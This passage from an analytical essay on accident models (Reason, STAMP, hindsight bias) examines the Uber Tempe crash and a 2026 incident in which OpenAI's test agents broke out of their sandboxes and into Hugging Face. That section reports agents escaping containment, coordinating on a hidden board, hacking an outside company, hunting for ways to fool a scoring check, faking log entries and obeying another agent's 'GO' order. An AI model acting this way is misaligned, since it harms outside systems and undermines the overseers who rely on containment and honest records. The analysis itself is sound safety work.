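The criminal case was much narrower and focused on Vasquez. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court, according to *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for AI systems. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The plea agreement allowed the offence to become a misdemeanour if she completed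 probation, according to ABC15.

These outcomes are compatible because the NTSB, by regulation, does not assign blame. Vasquez's inattention mattered, since an alert operator would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. But anyone who learned about the crash only from the criminal case might conclude that Uber just needed a more conscientious employee. After Zeebrugge, prosecutors at least tried to hold the company and its managers criminally responsible.

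In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued that investigators who want to assign blame often stop when they find someone suitable. One of her examples is an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, as the chart suggested, but the computer selected a different beacon and the aircraft turned towards mountains. The pilot's failure to check, the inconsistent chart, the computer's display and the airline's training can each explain the wrong turn, so the facts do not require an investigator to name only one of them as the cause.

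### STAMP: safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control instead of preventing failures. A system is safe if its controls enforce certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and an accident happens when the controls do not enforce them.

Each controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, gives commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It decides what to do from a process model, meaning its current picture of the thing it controls. Uber's software, for example, used its sensors to update a picture of the road and sent commands to the steering and brakes. Controllers also form a hierarchy, so the operator supervised the software, Uber's managers supervised the operator, and regulators were supposed to supervise Uber:

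| Controller | What it controlled | Missing constraint | Missing feedback or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Companies that test automated cars | No tests on public roads until experts have reviewed the safety plan | Arizona required no application |
| Uber's managers | Operators and the software's design | No test may depend on one person's unbroken attention | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings |
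| Operator | The software and the car | Someone must watch the road whenever the software is driving | Nothing warned her when she looked away or when the delay began |
| Software | Steering and brakes | Slow down for anything moving towards the car's path, whatever its class | It had discarded Herzberg's earlier positions |
| Car's built-in safety system | Emergency braking | Brake hard if a collision is imminent | Uber had switched the system off |

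The constraint on the operator was a company rule, but nobody enforced it. The process model was also wrong at three levels. The software represented Herzberg as a stationary object or a vehicle in the next lane, Vasquez assumed that the car could manage without her, and Uber's managers assumed that she was watching. Information that could have corrected each mistake was already available to the software in Herzberg's earlier positions, to Vasquez through the windscreen, and to the managers in the camera recordings.

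Almost nothing on the car malfunctioned. The sensors detected Herzberg, the system reported no faults, and the delay worked as Uber's engineers had intended. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, wrote that software usually contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended when that behaviour is unsafe in the wider system. The underlying mistake is often a missing or wrong requirement. Uber, for example, did not require its software to expect jaywalkers. Leveson's description fits two parts of the system less well, because Uber did not intend the software to keep changing its classification of Herzberg, and Vasquez broke a clear rule.

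Engineers can also apply STAMP before an accident, using a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine how each command could cause harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists four ways: a controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unnecessary one, give a command at the wrong time or maintain it for the wrong length of time. Uber's delay guarded against unnecessary braking, but it also meant that the car would brake late when braking was necessary. An engineer who worked through all four would have had to consider both dangers.

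The control structure shows how the safeguards depended on one another. Uber's engineers let the software delay braking because they expected the operator to take over, and the operator looked away because she so rarely had to intervene. A list of failed barriers would contain most of the same facts. The NTSB wrote about "layers of safety redundancy" and found the disabled brakes, the missing second operator and the weak supervision without using STAMP. But a list makes these failures look separate, and Leveson criticises Reason's Swiss cheese model on similar grounds.

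The two approaches can also lead to different remedies. Someone with a list of barriers will tend to restore the missing ones. Leveson advises engineers to write down the assumptions behind a design and keep checking them. Uber could have used recordings it already had to measure how much of the time its operators watched the road, and would probably have discovered that its main assumption was false.

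STAMP has some of the same problems as Reason's model. After an accident, an analyst can easily name a constraint that would have prevented it, and the control structure does not show how much each missing constraint contributed. Leveson wrote in 2026 that scientific comparisons with traditional methods were only beginning, so there is little evidence yet that STAMP prevents more accidents.

### What Uber changed

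Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph:

| Earlier condition | Change | How far it solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Software lost earlier positions and did not expect jaywalkers | It keeps the positions and can predict a crossing anywhere | Corrects the failure seen in the crash |
| One-second delay and no hard braking to soften an impact | Uber removed the delay and allows hard braking | Largely solves it, but Uber had reported on false alarms only at up to 25 mph |
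| Volvo's safety systems switched off | They stay on | Restores a separate safeguard |
| One operator | Two operators | Restores the second observer |
| Weak supervision | A camera system sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds | Checks attention directly, though people must still monitor a system that seldom fails |
| No safety management | A separate safety department, with a full management system due by 2024 | A beginning, in the NTSB's judgement |

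Uber ran a simulation in which its new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that the engineers had fixed the known fault, but it is weak evidence about other situations, because they knew the test scenario in advance. The lower speed limit gave more general protection, because at the same rate of braking a car needs less than a third as much distance to stop from 25 mph as from 45 mph.

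Uber could not fix government oversight of the whole industry. Pennsylvania published guidance for testing automated cars in July 2018, partly in response to the crash. Applying for a permit there was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before granting approval. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death but did not change its rules. In November 2019 the NTSB noted that other companies could still test cars there just as Uber had.

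## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: AI agents break into another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI says it did not connect the agents with the break-in until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

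The incident is unusually well documented, but mostly by OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. They agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, the models' training or the planned remedies, so almost everything known about what OpenAI's staff saw and did comes from OpenAI.

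### A test of hacking ability

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test to learn how capable its models were and what safeguards they would need before release. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should have isolated it from the internet and from other agents.

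The agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then entered Hugging Face using login credentials that people had left exposed online, as well as flaws in the company's systems.

About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. In July OpenAI described the research model as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August OpenAI wrote that it had never intended to release the model. The later description makes the incident sound more remote from OpenAI's products, but METR did not investigate whether the model contributed to those products indirectly, for example by generating training data.

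METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board inside the software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. These figures cover only the agents that found the board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched, so they do not show how a typical agent behaved.

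The attack was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But the published paper on ExploitGym describes a second check, on whether an agent used the intended weakness, and the agents assumed in their reasoning that OpenAI would apply it. METR concluded that they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

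OpenAI's technical report describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the reason for the attack. One weakness of METR's conclusion is that the researchers gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because the records were far too long for three people to read. They warned that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

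The harm was limited. The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later account that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told people the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

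The incident resembles an organisational accident under the safeguards test, because several layers of protection failed at two companies. But the same access could have allowed far more damage, so the incident was closer to a precursor in terms of the harm it did.

### Who noticed, and when

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from their sandboxes | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
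| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new board and shared Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI has reported no response in these days |
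| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's internal networks | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, find the connection and announce it |

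Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The technical report supports this, except that responders did notice the warning on 27 June. They had worked out that agents were using the software service to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. The report does not explain why on-call staff then thought the run could continue.

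Eight days later, the leaders who dealt with the service's failure had to decide whether testing could safely resume. In an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, they did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though one group at OpenAI had seen it in May and another in June.

The repair was also too narrow. OpenAI blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator rights and removed a login they all shared, so it dealt with a specific instance of the problem, which Reason calls a token. Within a day or so of the restart, agents had reached the internet by another route.

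OpenAI's eventual discovery was partly luck. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert. Hugging Face might still have linked the break-in to OpenAI, because the address of OpenAI's software service appeared in its investigation.

Luck may also have limited the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped, so this is not evidence that a safeguard worked.

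Hugging Face found the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff had to run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. OpenAI had switched off similar filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

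### The conditions before the test

OpenAI switched off the filters deliberately, and the decision was defensible. A hacking test with the filters on would mostly measure the filters, and OpenAI needed to know what a model could do if somebody got round them. But the decision removed one layer of protection, so safety depended more on the others. OpenAI also gave the agents only brief, general background instructions instead of the fuller ones in its products, which tell a model to stay within its task.

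OpenAI later found, in a preliminary result, that its normal product settings could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A 100-fold reduction would cut 700 attackers to seven, but seven could still be enough when one agent can pass its discoveries to all the others.

The network arrangements led to a common-cause failure. Each sandbox was separate, but many used the same software service with the same login. The service had internet access, so it could connect the agents both to each other and to the outside world. OpenAI had introduced it partly for safety, so that the sandboxes would not have to contact public websites directly. It was an example of Perrow's warning that safety devices can create new ways for a system to fail.

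OpenAI did not monitor these tests with the software it already used on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work. The software looked for signs of cheating or dangerous plans in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

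That is plausible, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the software, much as Uber tested its new driving software on a crash its engineers already understood. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and the run continued even though the 27 June alert reached the right people.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. For each task, the ratio is

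(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Difficulty explains only part of this, since agents on hard tasks also ran for longer and had more time to find the board. OpenAI had given some of them much larger budgets for reasoning than its customers can buy.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs, or about 270 to 360 tasks, were impossible to break into in the intended way. Either that estimate is too high, or OpenAI's models earned credit for dozens of these tasks by other means. The second is quite possible, because OpenAI's scoring did not check how the models completed a task. If the models did use other means, the scores overstated the skill the test was supposed to measure.

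Training had made the agents more likely to look for a way around an impossible task. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which makes the behaviour that led to them more common. One agent that had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original found a flaw in the test that let it copy the original, and was rewarded. OpenAI reviewed one training run and found that such probing and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common as training went on.

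Hugging Face had latent conditions too. Its system for processing datasets could run commands hidden in a malicious file, and some of its users had accidentally published their login credentials. The attack happened over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its response had been slower at weekends.

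### What counts as the active failure?

The break-in looks like an active failure. It had an immediate adverse effect, and it broke a rule, because each agent had been instructed to use only the specified weakness. The agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but continued. If a person had done this, it would be a violation, much like Vasquez's decision to watch a show while the car drove itself.

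But Vasquez was there to operate a system safely, whereas these agents were the thing OpenAI was testing. The sandboxes existed because a model might do something dangerous. On this view, an agent is more like the flammable liquid at Texas City, a hazard that people have to contain. The active failures would be human ones: the advice on 27 June to let the run continue, and the decision on 7 July to resume testing. The decision to resume had the more immediate effect, although the people who made it lacked information that their colleagues had.

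Comparing the agents to a flammable liquid helps in deciding who was responsible, but it leaves out that they searched for holes, tested them and told others what they had found. A liquid escapes only if it happens to reach a hole. In most of Reason's examples the trigger comes by chance, but here it was the agents' search, and repeating it thousands of times made success likely.

Suppose that each agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, and that 1,200 agents try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

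1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

On average, about one agent gets out if the agents cannot communicate, but they may all get out if the first to succeed can post instructions for the rest. A sandbox that seems very safe when engineers test it with one agent can therefore be unsafe with a thousand. This made the message board a more serious weakness than it might have seemed in June.

Some of the agents also refused, so they were not only a hazard. One reached the board, described what it saw there as "clearly unethical" and did not take part. Another first reasoned that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it. Training had given the agents some restraint, which worked as one more safeguard, but a message from another agent could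 defeat it.

### Did the agents go rogue?

Some people object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the company that ran them. All the conditions at OpenAI resulted from decisions by its staff, who switched off the filters, connected the sandboxes to a shared service, left the monitoring software off and restarted the tests two days after discovering a serious break-in. A report that a rogue agent had attacked Hugging Face would omit these decisions, just as the criminal case after the Tempe crash omitted most of Uber's.

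The security specialist Bruce Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under American computer crime law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet and led to its author's conviction under the same law. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released his program on purpose, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose to send agents into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Even if he is right, OpenAI could still have been negligent.

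Others could reply that this account treats the agents' behaviour as an ordinary leak, when the behaviour was itself a cause. The best evidence for this is from 8 May, two months before the attack. During training, an agent completing a spreadsheet could not open some of the links it needed, so it tried to break into the software service to reach them. This was not a hacking test, and the agent's task gave it no reason to attack anything. A learned habit of forcing a way past obstacles can explain this attempt in a way that bad arrangements for ExploitGym cannot.

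The evidence on where the habit came from is weaker. OpenAI searched its old training records for behaviour it already knew about, and wrote only that rewarding such behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did later. METR had agreed not to investigate the question. The research model accounted for 95% of the agents involved, but OpenAI has not published how many copies of each model it launched, so this share does not show that the research model was more prone to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol.

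The two views are compatible, and both are largely right. The agents' habits were a latent condition that people had created during training, so pointing to them does not excuse the company. "Rogue" is a poor word for the agents mainly because they did what their training had rewarded. But unlike a badly designed sandbox, the habits remain with the model wherever it is used. A stronger sandbox would protect outsiders during tests, but it would not help a customer who gives the same model a broken spreadsheet. Helping that customer requires better training, which would still leave the sandbox weak when the next model arrived.

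### Incidents at other developers

Other developers had this problem too. On 30 July OpenAI's competitor Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. METR also notes that agents from other companies had set up improvised message boards, citing a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

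Both companies' hacking tests had an unintended path to real computers, but OpenAI's seems to have been harder to find. OpenAI's agents had to discover new flaws in the software service, whereas "misconfigured" suggests that somebody had set up Anthropic's tests wrongly from the start. Checking the settings would help with Anthropic's problem but not much with OpenAI's.

Testing firms could spread such mistakes from one developer to another. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, that OpenAI described incidents involving the AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Separate incidents can still share a cause. If one contractor builds test environments for several developers, a single wrong setting could expose real systems in all their tests.

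### One event or a whole class?

OpenAI's first repairs after 19 July were specific to this event. Staff closed the flaws the agents had used, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, blocked ExploitGym and removed the software service from the research environment. These steps were necessary, but they give little protection against agents that can find new flaws, as the repair of 5–6 July had already shown.

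The later changes are broader. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for high-risk work, with two separate layers of network control, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to let an agent out. This directly addresses the common-cause failure, as long as the two layers do not both depend on some other service.

The company also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. This could catch many kinds of misbehaviour, but only while models write down what they are doing. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and that about 7% faked a few entries in small trials. They did not similarly try to disguise their reasoning, and METR is not sure why. If a future model disguised its reasoning, the monitoring would be much less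 useful.

The most valuable change may be a new rule that responders should pause the activity after an alert of the most serious kind, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule applies whatever flaw or behaviour set off the alert, and it reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. A similar rule on 27 June would probably have stopped the run.

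OpenAI also plans to change how it trains its models, by rewarding agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and by teaching them to distrust instructions from agents without authority. Agents will meet impossible tasks in ordinary work too, as happened with the spreadsheet, so deleting such tasks from ExploitGym would be easier but would not solve the problem. It is harder to check whether the new training works than whether a sandbox contains the agents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to assess whether a developer's remedies would reliably deal with the root causes. METR's own investigation of this incident did not assess this.

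These changes delayed OpenAI's research. On 25 July the company stopped all use and training of the research model and of models derived from it. In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Managers at Texas City and NASA had usually given in to pressure to keep to budgets and schedules, so OpenAI's willingness to delay its main product is significant, although it came after a public embarrassment.

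The first real test of the remedies came within a month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

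The September escape was much less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face, but an agent had again found a way past limits on its internet access, so OpenAI's containment was still incomplete. OpenAI responded much better than in June, when staff let the run continue even though they knew agents had misused the software service. So far, the remedies seem to have improved OpenAI's response to escapes more than its ability to prevent them.

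Official inquiries have moved more slowly. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and The Record reported in July that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

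## What the cases share, and how far the model explains them

Weaknesses that people had created earlier contributed to all six accidents, as Reason's model predicts. The triggers varied much more, and so did the part that operators played:

| Accident | Main latent conditions | Local trigger | Operators' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeebrugge, 1987 | Undivided car deck; no door light on the bridge; unsuitable berth | Assistant bosun asleep; high tide | Sailed with the doors open |
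| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Training that ignored boiling in the core; misleading valve light | Relief valve stuck open | Cut the emergency cooling |
| Challenger, 1986 | Joint that opened at ignition; acceptance of damaged O-rings | Cold night | None |
| Texas City, 2005 | Open vent; faulty level instruments; trailers nearby | Outlet valve closed during startup | Overfilled the tower |
| Tempe, 2018 | Software not designed for jaywalkers; Volvo's brakes switched off; one operator | Pedestrian crossing at night | Watched a phone |
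| Hugging Face, 2026 | Shared software service; monitoring off; agents trained to persist | Agents' search for clues about the scoring | Staff let the test continue, then resumed it after a break-in |

Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, arrange accidents along a similar range. They put Challenger at one end, because its crew could have done nothing, and Chernobyl at the other, where they think active failures dominated. They place the Herald in the middle. Three Mile Island belongs closer to Chernobyl, since its core would have survived if the operators had left the pumps alone.

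The organisations involved also had warnings before every accident, and their safeguards were less separate than they seemed:

| Accident | Earlier warnings | Weakness the safeguards shared | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeebrugge | Sailings with open doors; captains' requests for lights | Everyone relied on the assistant bosun | Ferry company's managers |
| Three Mile Island | The same mistake at Davis-Besse; engineers' memos | All the operators had learned to trust one misleading gauge | Babcock & Wilcox; the NRC |
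| Challenger | Burnt O-rings; engineers' objections | Movement of the joint could unseat both rings | Managers at Thiokol and NASA |
| Texas City | Eight serious incidents at the same vent system | Poor maintenance of alarms and sight glass | BP's managers, and Amoco's before them |
| Tempe | 18 operators caught using phones | Engineers relied on the operator, who relied on the software | Uber's managers; Arizona |
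| Hugging Face | Message board seen in May; alert in June | Sandboxes used one service and login | OpenAI's managers and responders |

The cases are most alike in having safeguards that shared a weakness, but those weaknesses need different remedies. A larger maintenance budget could have paid for repairs to both the alarm and the sight glass at Texas City. It would not have helped Challenger, where both seals depended on the movement of the same metal parts.

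The warnings also failed for different reasons. The ferry company's managers understood the request for lights and refused it. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had a clear analysis but did not pass it to the plants. NASA studied the O-ring damage and accepted it. BP and Uber had revealing records that hardly anyone examined. At OpenAI, different teams knew about different parts of the problem. Telling managers to listen to their staff would have been good advice at Zeebrugge, but at Texas City somebody first had to look at the startup records.

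### Hindsight bias

All these warnings look clear now. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested it by giving students a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Twenty students read only the account. Four more groups of 20 read it with an extra sentence that stated how the war ended, and each group got a different ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, judging from the account:

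| Ending | Estimate without knowing any ending | Estimate by the group that believed this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The estimates in the last column add up to about 171%, so they cannot all be right. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using this war and three other events. In every comparison, believing that an ending had happened raised the probability people gave it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, but the average rise was still 9.2 points.

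Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An engineer's memo about a stuck valve may similarly seem more important to someone who knows that a stuck valve later caused a meltdown.

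The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. Students reading a short text also differ from professional investigators, who may have months to study what people knew at the time.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, accepts that hindsight can make people too quick to find negligence, but argues that hindsight is a virtue when the aim is to prevent another accident. Investigators can see things nobody involved could see, such as the open relief valve at Three Mile Island. This is true, but hindsight can also distort prevention. If investigators overestimate how clearly a memo stood out, they may tell people to read more carefully when the real problem was that the memo arrived among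 a hundred others.

Young and colleagues suggest working forward from what people knew at each moment instead of backward from the disaster. The comparison of temperature and O-ring damage before Challenger's last flight holds up well by this standard, because it needed only data that NASA and Thiokol already had.

### The missing comparison group

Even if the warnings really were clear, six disasters cannot show how often organisations ignore similar warnings and nothing happens. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 chemical plants have a major accident, and that investigators find ignored warnings at nine of them. What this means depends on the other 990 plants:

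| Plants without an accident that ignored warnings | Accident risk where people ignored warnings | Accident risk elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 198 (20%) | 9 in 207, or 4.3% | 1 in 793, or 0.13% |
| 891 (90%) | 9 in 900, or 1% | 1 in 100, or 1% |

Ignored warnings are an excellent sign of danger in the first case, but in the second they don't help distinguish dangerous plants from safe ones. The ten accident reports would be identical in both cases, so reading them more carefully could not show which case is true.

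At Texas City, the liquid rose beyond the gauge's range in the fatal startup, as it had in 14 of the 18 earlier ones. Filling beyond that range was dangerous, but it did not distinguish the day of the explosion from an ordinary startup. On that day, the outlet also stayed closed for about three hours.

Reason came to share this concern. Young and colleagues report that at two conferences in 2003 he listed several problems with "remote factors", meaning causes far back in an organisation's history or outside it. He said that many systems share these factors, that managers can seldom change them, and that only causes closer to the event distinguish accidents from normal operation. He even suggested that researchers should return to studying individuals, including those whose actions prevent accidents.

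This is a serious concession, but it weakens the hope of predicting accidents from latent conditions more than the case for removing them. Oxygen cannot explain why one house burned and its neighbour did not, because almost every house contains enough for a fire, yet no ordinary fire can burn without it. Similarly, many ferries with undivided car decks never capsized, so the design was a poor guide to which ship would sink, but changing it could still have saved one.

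### How far back should an investigator go?

Investigators can always look for an earlier cause, and Reason's model gives no rule for when to stop. For example, the Herald's bow was low because of the berth, the ship used that berth because managers had moved it to the Zeebrugge route, and the managers had commercial reasons for the move. Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason's 1997 warning that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes distant in time and place.

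Distant causes usually have weaker effects. Suppose that removing any cause in a chain prevents the next event half the time. Removing the last cause then prevents half of the accidents, but removing one five steps before the accident prevents only about 3% (0.5⁵). A distant cause may still be worth removing if it contributes to many kinds of accident, as a weak regulator might.

Young and colleagues think an Australian inquiry looked too far back for the causes of a 1999 accident in which a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a wet runway at Bangkok. The captain had told the first officer to abandon the landing and climb away. About four seconds later, the captain reduced the engines' power without explanation, and the aircraft landed. The inquiry used Reason's model and identified weaknesses in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues argue that if the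 captain acted irrationally, these latent conditions were irrelevant.

The critics are right that poor training for wet runways doesn't explain why the captain changed his mind. But the training could have affected whether the crew stopped the aircraft after landing. One of the critics, John Faulkner, was a former manager of flight safety at Qantas, the airline involved, so he was not a neutral judge of its management.

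Hopkins offers a practical rule for when to stop looking for causes. He treats each failed barrier as a "but-for" cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without that failure. An accident has endless causes of this kind. For example, an injured worker would also have been unhurt if he had stayed at home that day. Hopkins therefore advises investigators to concentrate on the causes that somebody can control.

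The but-for test is useful for ruling out dramatic failures that made little difference. The closed feedwater valves at Three Mile Island, for example, disabled a safeguard but hardly affected the outcome. The test works less well for causes such as fatigue. An investigator can say that exhaustion made a mistake more likely, but not whether the board operator at Texas City would have noticed the rising liquid after a week's rest.

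What counts as controllable also depends on who is asking. A shift supervisor cannot change a refinery's budget, but its chief executive can. The Human Diver's blog post *Stop Rules* describes a 2010 study of 22 accident investigators in which the most common answer was that they stopped looking for causes when they could propose a remedy. If so, an investigator whose employer will only pay for training is likely to conclude that poor training was the cause. Other investigators stop even sooner, at the person closest to the accident. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes this as the usual pattern in many fields.

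### Is the model linear?

According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Nancy Leveson, who developed STAMP, called the model "simply another version of Heinrich's Domino Model" and objected that it assumes independent barriers. They also describe how Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, sorts accident models into three groups. In simple linear models, one event leads to the next, as with dominoes. In complex linear models, latent conditions and unsafe acts add up until they defeat the barriers. In systemic models, causes and effects influence each other in both directions. Hollnagel put Reason's model in the complex linear group, and *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still treats it as a chain of events.

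Hopkins has a convincing answer to the comparison between Reason's barriers and a row of dominoes. The first domino to fall knocks down the rest, but when one barrier fails, the next will normally hold.

Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics attack only the 2000 Swiss cheese drawing and ignore Reason's other versions, such as the 1995 one with feedback arrows. They consider the model systemic because it covers the whole organisation, including senior managers. They think the real disagreement is between Reason's metaphor of pathogens that combine loosely and Rasmussen's metaphor of people adapting to their circumstances until a larger pattern emerges.

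This dispute is partly about what "systemic" means. Larouzee and Le Coze call a model systemic if it covers the whole system, while Hollnagel also requires causes that work in loops, so Reason's model can meet the first definition without meeting the second. The loops matter in practice, though, and a single arrow through a row of slices cannot represent them. Each time NASA accepted some damage to the O-rings, further damage seemed more normal. At Uber, the better the software performed, the less reason the operator had to watch it.

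The criticism that the model treats safeguards as independent applies to the drawing but not to Reason's theory, since he argued that a poor culture could weaken every safeguard at once. Hopkins agrees that barriers often depend on each other but says this "is not the fault of the model". Still, people who see only separate slices have little reason to look for a weakness that the safeguards share, and there was a shared weakness in all six accidents.

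Larouzee and Le Coze also suspect that some critics had commercial reasons to promote a replacement for Reason's model. This proves little, because Reason had commercial interests too. He and Wreathall ran a consultancy whose clients included British Airways, BP and the NRC.

### What usefulness can show

Perneger's survey of health professionals, *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, shows that many people learn little from the drawing. The 85 respondents, who all said they knew the model well, agreed with his interpretation on an average of 15.3 out of 23 statements. Random answers would have scored 11.5, and a blank form would have scored 12, because respondents got credit for leaving statements that didn't fit the model unticked. They ticked only 5.3 of the 11 statements that did fit, and those who claimed to know the model best did no better than the others.

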